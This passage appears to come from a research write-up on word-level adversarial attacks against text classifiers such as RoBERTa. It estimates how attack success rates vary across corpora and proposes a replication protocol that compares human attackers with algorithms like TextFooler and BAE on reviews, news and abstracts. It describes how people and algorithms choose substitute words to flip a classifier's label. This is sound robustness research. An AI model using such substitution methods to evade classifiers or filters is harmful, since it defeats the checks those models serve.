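83.3 ± 2.57 × 17.0 × 1.08 = 83.3 ± 47.3,

or from 36% to 131%. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so the formula fits these numbers badly. Calculating with the logarithm of the odds, log[p / (1 − p)], and converting back keeps the limits between 0 and 100%. The interval is then 17% to 99.7%. Six corpora and about 142,000 successful attacks therefore leave almost any success rate possible on a seventh.

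This result depends heavily on IMDb. Without IMDb, the first formula gives a range of 68% to 111%, which excludes IMDb's own value, while the log-odds version gives 37% to 99.5%, which includes it. With so few corpora, a prediction depends as much on the assumed shape of the variation as on the data.

Adding corpora can narrow the prediction interval only so much. If the standard deviation stayed at 17 points, 20 corpora would still leave a margin of about 37 points either way, and an unlimited number would leave 33. To narrow it further, researchers would have to explain why the rates differ. If a tight query cap on long texts caused the low rate on IMDb, a model that includes text length and the query cap could predict the rate on a new corpus much more precisely. The prediction would still apply only to sentiment and abuse, because none of the six corpora has topic labels.

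### A protocol for news and academic abstracts

The human-attacker study on IMDb is a good candidate for replication because its edits are public. The proposal below keeps the study's task but changes parts of the design that would make a comparison between corpora hard to interpret.

| Condition | Texts | Example of two labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews by verdict | IMDb reviews | Positive, negative |
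| Reviews by genre | The same reviews | Comedy, horror |
| News by topic | Complete short news articles | Business, science |
| Abstracts by field | Abstracts of academic articles | Biology, physics |

The two review conditions differ only in the task. The classifier identifies the subject in the news, abstract and review-by-genre conditions, so differences among these three are more likely to come from register.

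1. *Choose the texts.* Draw 240 texts at random for each condition, all between 120 and 220 words, with equal numbers for each label. Half of the reviews should come from the 170 that people attacked in the original study, as far as they fit the length range and the genre labels, and half should be new. As with HateBench, this separates a change of texts from a change of everything else.
2. *Train the classifiers.* Train RoBERTa, the original target classifier, on the same number of texts in each condition, with five seeds. Choose pairs of labels that give similar accuracy, ideally 90% to 95%, and look for accidental cues before anyone attacks. A newer classifier can label the recorded edits afterwards, which tests whether they transfer to it.
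3. *Recruit the attackers.* Assign 60 people to each condition, 12 for each seed, with four texts each. Run the abstracts condition twice, once with general crowdworkers and once with people who have a degree in one of the two fields. Record everyone's language proficiency.
4. *Change the interface.* Show the texts in random order. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, every worker started with the shortest review, so practice and length increased together. Colour the important words in two of the four texts, chosen at random, and leave the other two plain.
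5. *Run the algorithms.* Attack the same texts and classifiers with TextFooler, BAE, Genetic, SememePSO and BERT-Attack. Run each one with its usual settings and again with no more queries than people made, a comparison that the original study suggests for future work.
6. *Check the labels.* Have five new raters choose the label of each altered text and each original, using the same rule in every condition. Specialists should rate the abstracts.
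7. *Fix the analysis in advance.* Publish the analysis program before collecting any edits. Khan and P did something similar for a defence, recording a digital fingerprint of its code before they had any results on the attacks they had held back.

The samples are large enough to detect the bigger patterns. If three quarters of the texts keep their label, as on IMDb, 60 people would provide about 1,800 word pairs. If the correlation among one person's edits is 0.1, the design effect is about 4, and the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.6 between two conditions in how much log frequency drops. Detecting differences as small as those between some of the IMDb percentages would require many more people.

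Paying 300 participants to produce the attacks would cost roughly $6,900. The original study paid $12.40 for an estimated hour of work, but people took 111 minutes on average, so paying the intended hourly rate means about $23 each. Specialists would probably ask for more. Collecting five ratings for each human-edited text and five for its original would take 12,000 ratings, which would cost £600 at the 5 pence per rating that the original raters received. Rating the algorithms' texts would cost extra.

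A non-significant result alone should not count against a pattern, because a small study can miss a real one. Each row below therefore gives a limit set in advance, and a pattern fails only if the whole 95% interval falls on the wrong side of that limit. The limits are judgements about the smallest effect worth calling the same pattern, and other researchers might choose different ones.

| Pattern on IMDb | Result that would count against it on news or abstracts |
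|---|---|
| People's substitutes are only slightly rarer than the original words, much less so than TextFooler's | TextFooler's drop in log frequency exceeds people's by less than 0.5, counted in general English; the IMDb gap was 1.9 |
| People choose fairly close replacements | People's replacements are further from the original words than those of both TextFooler and BAE |
| People replace words that carry sentiment, the label on IMDb | Words typical of the correct label make up less than 5 points more of the replaced words than of the whole text |
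| People change words near the start and end | Less than 45% of changes fall in the first and last fifths of the text, which contain 40% of the words |
| Attacks on salient words succeed more often | Without colouring, the correlation between saliency and success is below 0.15 |
| People need few queries | Without colouring, people's successful attacks take at least as many queries as those of the cheapest algorithm |

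The row on salient words needs the most data. The IMDb correlation of 0.26 comes from so few reviews that the true value could be anywhere from about 0.09 to 0.42. Each new group would have only about 90 usable texts without colouring, leaving a margin of error of about 0.2 either way, so the researchers would have to combine the groups for this test.

Film reviews labelled by verdict serve as a control. If a pattern also fails there, when new people work on a partly overlapping set of reviews, the failure is evidence against the original finding as well as its extension to other texts. If the pattern holds when reviews are labelled by verdict but fails when they are labelled by genre, the change of task probably explains the failure. If it holds with both sets of labels but fails on news and abstracts, it probably depends on register.

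For each pattern, the researchers can then apply the partial conjunction test to the three new conditions, using the specialists' results for the abstracts. They can claim that a pattern holds in at least two of the conditions if twice the second-smallest p-value is below 0.05. Separately, they can compare the crowdworkers' attacks on the abstracts with the specialists'. If crowdworkers fail where specialists succeed, the obstacle is a lack of knowledge of the field, which researchers using crowdworkers alone would have mistaken for a property of academic prose.
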